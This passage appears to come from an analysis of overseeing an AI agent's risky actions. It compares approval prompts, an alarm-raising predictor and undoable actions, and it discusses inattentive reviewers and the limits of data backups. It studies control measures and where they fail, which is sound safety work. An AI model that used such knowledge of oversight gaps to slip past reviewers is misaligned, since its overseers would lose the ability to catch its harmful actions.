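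| Response | Prompts | Catastrophes averted at best | Averted with inattentive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the whole risky class | 10,000 | 95 | 13 |
| Ask when the predictor raises an alarm | 10,098 | 99 | 13 |
| Use the predictor only within the class | 193 | 94 | 13 |
| Make actions undoable | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Undoing is the worst option if reviewers are perfect and the best if they are as inattentive as the testers. The third row probably looks worse than it should, because someone who receives 193 prompts instead of 10,000 might well read them. A firm could reserve those prompts for payments and messages, which backups can't reverse, and rely on saved copies to undo deletions.

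Restoring data from saved copies still depends on somebody noticing the loss in time. If a firm keeps copies for seven days and checks its accounts once a month, it will delete the copies it needs before it finds most errors in the accounts.
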